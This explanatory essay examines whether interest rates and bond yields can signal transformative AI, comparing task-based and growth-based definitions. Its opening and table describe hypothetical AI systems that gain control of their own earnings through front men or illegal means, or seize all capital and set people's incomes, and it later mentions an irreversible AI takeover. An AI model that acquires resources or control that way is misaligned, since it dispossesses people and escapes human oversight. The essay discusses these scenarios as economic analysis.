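The AI-owned economy comes from Growiec and colleagues, who call it a "dual human-TAI economy" (TAI is transformative AI). In this scenario, AI systems control their own earnings through legal rights, human front men or illegal means. They respect people's property but build up capital of their own, until the human share of the economy is negligible.

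Suppose AI systems own 1% of the economy and their part grows 40% a year, while the human part grows 2%. After about 18 years, world GDP growth passes 30%, and the technology qualifies as aligned. People's incomes have grown 2% a year throughout. Inequality among people might even fall, because the gains would be going to the AI systems rather than to a few rich families. In a harsher version, the AI stops respecting property, takes all the capital and sets people's incomes at any level it chooses, possibly zero.

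Most people could also gain little from obedient AI. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. If machines did all the work and obeyed their owners, most of the gains would go to very few people.

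Chow and colleagues claim that the choice of definition isn't important. They were studying interest rates, not classifying every possible future, so the fair test of that claim is whether the missing cases would change what happens to rates.

### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In the standard model it follows a formula called the Ramsey rule:

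r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ combines impatience with the risk of death, and σ measures how strongly people want to smooth their consumption, avoiding lean years followed by rich ones. (The November 2023 paper writes the last term as g/σ, because it uses σ for people's willingness to shift consumption between years.)

If σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Someone who expects to consume 30% more next year therefore values a dollar next year at about 77 cents today. To lend a dollar, they would want $1.30 back, plus a little for impatience. In Chow and colleagues' example, σ is 1 and ρ, the rate of impatience, is 1%, so the real rate is 3% with growth of 2% and 31% with growth of 30%. Real rates in their data have never gone above 5%.

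Extinction risk works through ρ, since there is no point in saving if nobody will be alive to spend the money. A 10% chance of extinction each year adds about 10 percentage points to the interest rate. Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though a dying person can still leave money to their children, while extinction would leave no one to inherit it.

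The share of tasks that AI performs doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through its effect on savers' consumption and their chance of survival, so we can use the formula to test the missing cases:

| What savers expect | Growth of their consumption | Yearly risk of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| AI does every task, modest growth | 5% | 0 | 6% |
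| AI does every task, 11% growth that everyone shares | 11% | 0 | 12% |
| Explosive growth that everyone shares | 30% | 0 | 31% |
| Ordinary growth and a risk of extinction | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| AI-owned economy grows 35%, people's incomes 2% | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| AI takes control, and people get 5% poorer each year | −5% | 0 | −4% |

The claim holds for the rows with shared growth of 11% or 30%, because either would push interest rates far above anything on record. With 5% growth, the predicted rise is only three percentage points. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin agrees that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. Long-term rates had already risen by three or four percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and monetary policy.

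The claim fails in the bottom two rows. World GDP growth of 35% does nothing to interest rates if the people who lend money don't expect to consume more. And a takeover that leaves people alive but poorer has the opposite effect to extinction, because they would want to save for the bad years. (If they expected the AI to confiscate their savings, saving would be pointless and rates would rise after all.)

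On the morning of the interview in March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below 31%. Halperin infers that markets don't expect 30% growth soon. Investors who do expect it could profit well before it arrives if other investors came to agree and bond prices fell. This answers the objection that they have little reason to bet on it because they would collect their winnings just before dying or becoming so rich that the money hardly mattered.

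### How automation could lower interest rates

The simple Ramsey rule treats everyone as one average saver who knows what will happen. The economist Caleb Maresca drops that assumption in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. With most human labour automated and growth at 11%, the simple rule would put the real rate at 12%, but in Maresca's baseline the safe rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%.

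The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation that people who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Their savings go into safe assets, which pushes down the safe rate while the owners of AI get rich.

This motive can be strong. Suppose that a worker has a 90% chance of consuming 30% more next year and a 10% chance of consuming 70% less because of automation. Consumption grows by 20% on average, so the Ramsey rule without uncertainty gives a rate of 21%. But an extra dollar would be worth so much in the bad case that, with σ and ρ as before, the worker would lend at about −1.5%. The effect is milder in Wachter and Wachter's model, where growth of about 7% with substantial risk raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point.

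Chow and colleagues anticipated the problem of unequal gains. They replied that interest rates would rise even if only an elite expected to get rich, because wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices. They also argued that growth of 30% couldn't happen without benefits throughout the economy, but the AI-owned economy is a counterexample. Their first argument is stronger, since an elite that expected to be much richer would want to borrow, and at a rate near zero it could buy shares that return over 20%. Maresca's result therefore requires something that stops wealthy people from borrowing enough to push the rate back up, such as the risk of the shares or limits on credit.

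Maresca had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that paper, the share of AI labour each household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households race to invest before then, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

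In both papers, people change how they save because machines are about to take over their work. Only the task-based definition includes that fact. If AI discovered cheap fusion power and everyone kept working at rising wages, growth might pass 30% but workers would have no reason to panic. So the choice of definition can matter even for interest rates, where Chow and colleagues set it aside.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity that displaces their own consumption. They would pay a high price for the shares even though they dreaded the event. (An AI system generated everything in the paper except the preface.)

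### What bond yields do when companies release new models

Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect of AI news on the yields of US government bonds. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. Many of these periods overlap because 16 of the dates fall in 2025, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the effects of the releases.

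Bond yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model's release. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by how the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI changed on the forecasting site Metaculus. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The declines were statistically significant only for the 17 releases where it moved earlier.

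To test whether the result could be due to chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates and repeated the analysis. Across all releases, a fall this large in the 15 days on either side would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For the longer period, the figure is 13%. For the 17 "faster" releases alone, the figures are 0.7% for the shorter period and 4% for the longer one. The result remains statistically significant when any one release is dropped, but not when certain sets of two or three are. The investment firm PIMCO found a similar pattern with 43 releases, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. One measure of long-term real rates rose by about one percentage point from January 2023, but fell by about one point in total on the release days. The effect is probably real, but there are too few releases to be certain.

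The fall is much harder to interpret. In the simplest model, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or a world without scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, those would add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. For the second explanation to account for the whole fall, investors in 2022 must have put the chance of an extreme outcome at nearly 3% a year or more. By the Ramsey rule, real rates would then have been around 6%, but the 30-year rate ended that year at 1.6%. The first explanation requires investors to become more pessimistic about growth when AI improves faster than they expected.

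Andrews and Farboodi doubt these figures too and discuss other explanations. One is Maresca's, in which the people who hold safe bonds expect to lose from automation. Another is a savings glut, in which AI makes rich people richer and they save most of the gain, so they buy more bonds. AI growth might also improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, but then the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, and it mostly didn't. None of these explains why yields didn't rise when AI progress disappointed. That may be because even the "slower" releases, on average, slightly raised the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040.

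An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the blog Marginal Revolution answered the title's question with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may well take the possibility seriously. Both interpretations start from falling yields. The first fits the theory that transformative AI must raise interest rates, while the second treats any large, systematic reaction as a sign of belief. We can't tell from the reaction alone whether investors expect AI that does every task, growth of 30%, or neither.

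### Investment and new goods

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for Marginal Revolution, expects AI to raise interest rates for a different reason. In a March 2024 newspaper column, he predicted that real rates would rise for a considerable period, against the conventional view that they fall as societies become richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?* (2024) explains that chips, data centres and power stations are expensive, and that AI might make further projects worthwhile, such as desalination plants that open up dry land for building. Competition among companies to borrow would keep rates high for several decades, until the new wealth had replenished the supply of savings.

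If Cowen is right, high interest rates are weaker evidence of transformative AI than Chow and colleagues suggest, because a building boom can push rates up even if AI never performs every task or brings explosive growth. The Minneapolis Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that the five biggest investors in AI data centres may spend nearly $1 trillion by 2027, compared with about $5.5 trillion for all US private investment. This investment is already putting upward pressure on real rates, though it isn't yet the dominant force. Halperin accepts that borrowing by AI companies is probably raising rates already, and treats it as an addition to the argument about saving.

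Nicholas Decker makes a more basic objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Growth can mean better goods as well as more of them, as with televisions, which have become cheaper and much better. If a dollar will buy far better things in the future, people may want to save more now, and interest rates could fall. For example, someone who expected to be able to buy a medical treatment in 2045 that adds 20 years of healthy life would have a strong reason to save for it.

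Chow and colleagues concede that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. Envy could too, because if people cared only about how much they consumed compared with others, growth that raised everyone's consumption equally wouldn't make them save less. Neither exception affects the argument about extinction. Both apply whether transformative AI is defined by 30% growth or by the ability to do every task, so changing the definition doesn't avoid them.

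### Can one definition replace the other?

For forecasting, they aren't interchangeable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will do every cognitive task within 20 years, and then becomes certain from low interest rates that explosive growth won't happen in that time. How far the 50% should fall depends on how closely this person thinks the two go together:

| Chance that AI able to do every task would bring explosive growth | Chance of such AI, after ruling out explosive growth |
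|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

Anyone who treats the task and growth definitions as equivalent would conclude from low interest rates that AI able to do every task is almost certainly more than 20 years away, but someone who expects bottlenecks to limit growth would hardly change their forecast. Far more people forecast AI's abilities than its effect on growth. By June 2026, over 1,900 people had answered the Metaculus question about general AI that Andrews and Farboodi used, while only 144 had answered the one about 30% growth.

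If AI that does every task would make investors much richer, and they know it, the definitions are interchangeable for asset prices. The growth-based definition is then more convenient because growth enters the formula directly. If investors expect some people to lose their livelihoods, the task-based definition is a better starting point, because a model then needs to include who owns the machines and whose work they replace.

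The growth-based definition is usually the worse choice for policy triggers. A government might promise to pay everyone a basic income once growth reaches 30%. If machines then took over all the work while growth stayed at 3%, wages could collapse and the payments would never start. Growiec and colleagues instead organise their survey of redistributive policies by how many essential tasks AI can do. While people are still necessary for some of those tasks, wages remain a substantial share of income in the long run. Once AI can do them all, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital such as chips and robots, so only policies that spread that ownership or its proceeds can reduce inequality for long. A tax on AI services could help at first, but would eventually raise very little compared with the size of the economy.

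A task-based trigger is harder to use than one based on GDP, which governments already publish, because nobody can precisely measure the share of tasks AI can perform. Governments could use something easier to observe, such as a sustained fall in labour's share of income, but by then many people would already have lost out.

Neither definition makes a good trigger for safety rules. A rule that takes effect at extinction is useless, and one that takes effect only when AI can do every task may come too late, because Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. Regulators would need to test for dangerous abilities well before AI can do every task, and to look separately for evidence about the AI's goals.
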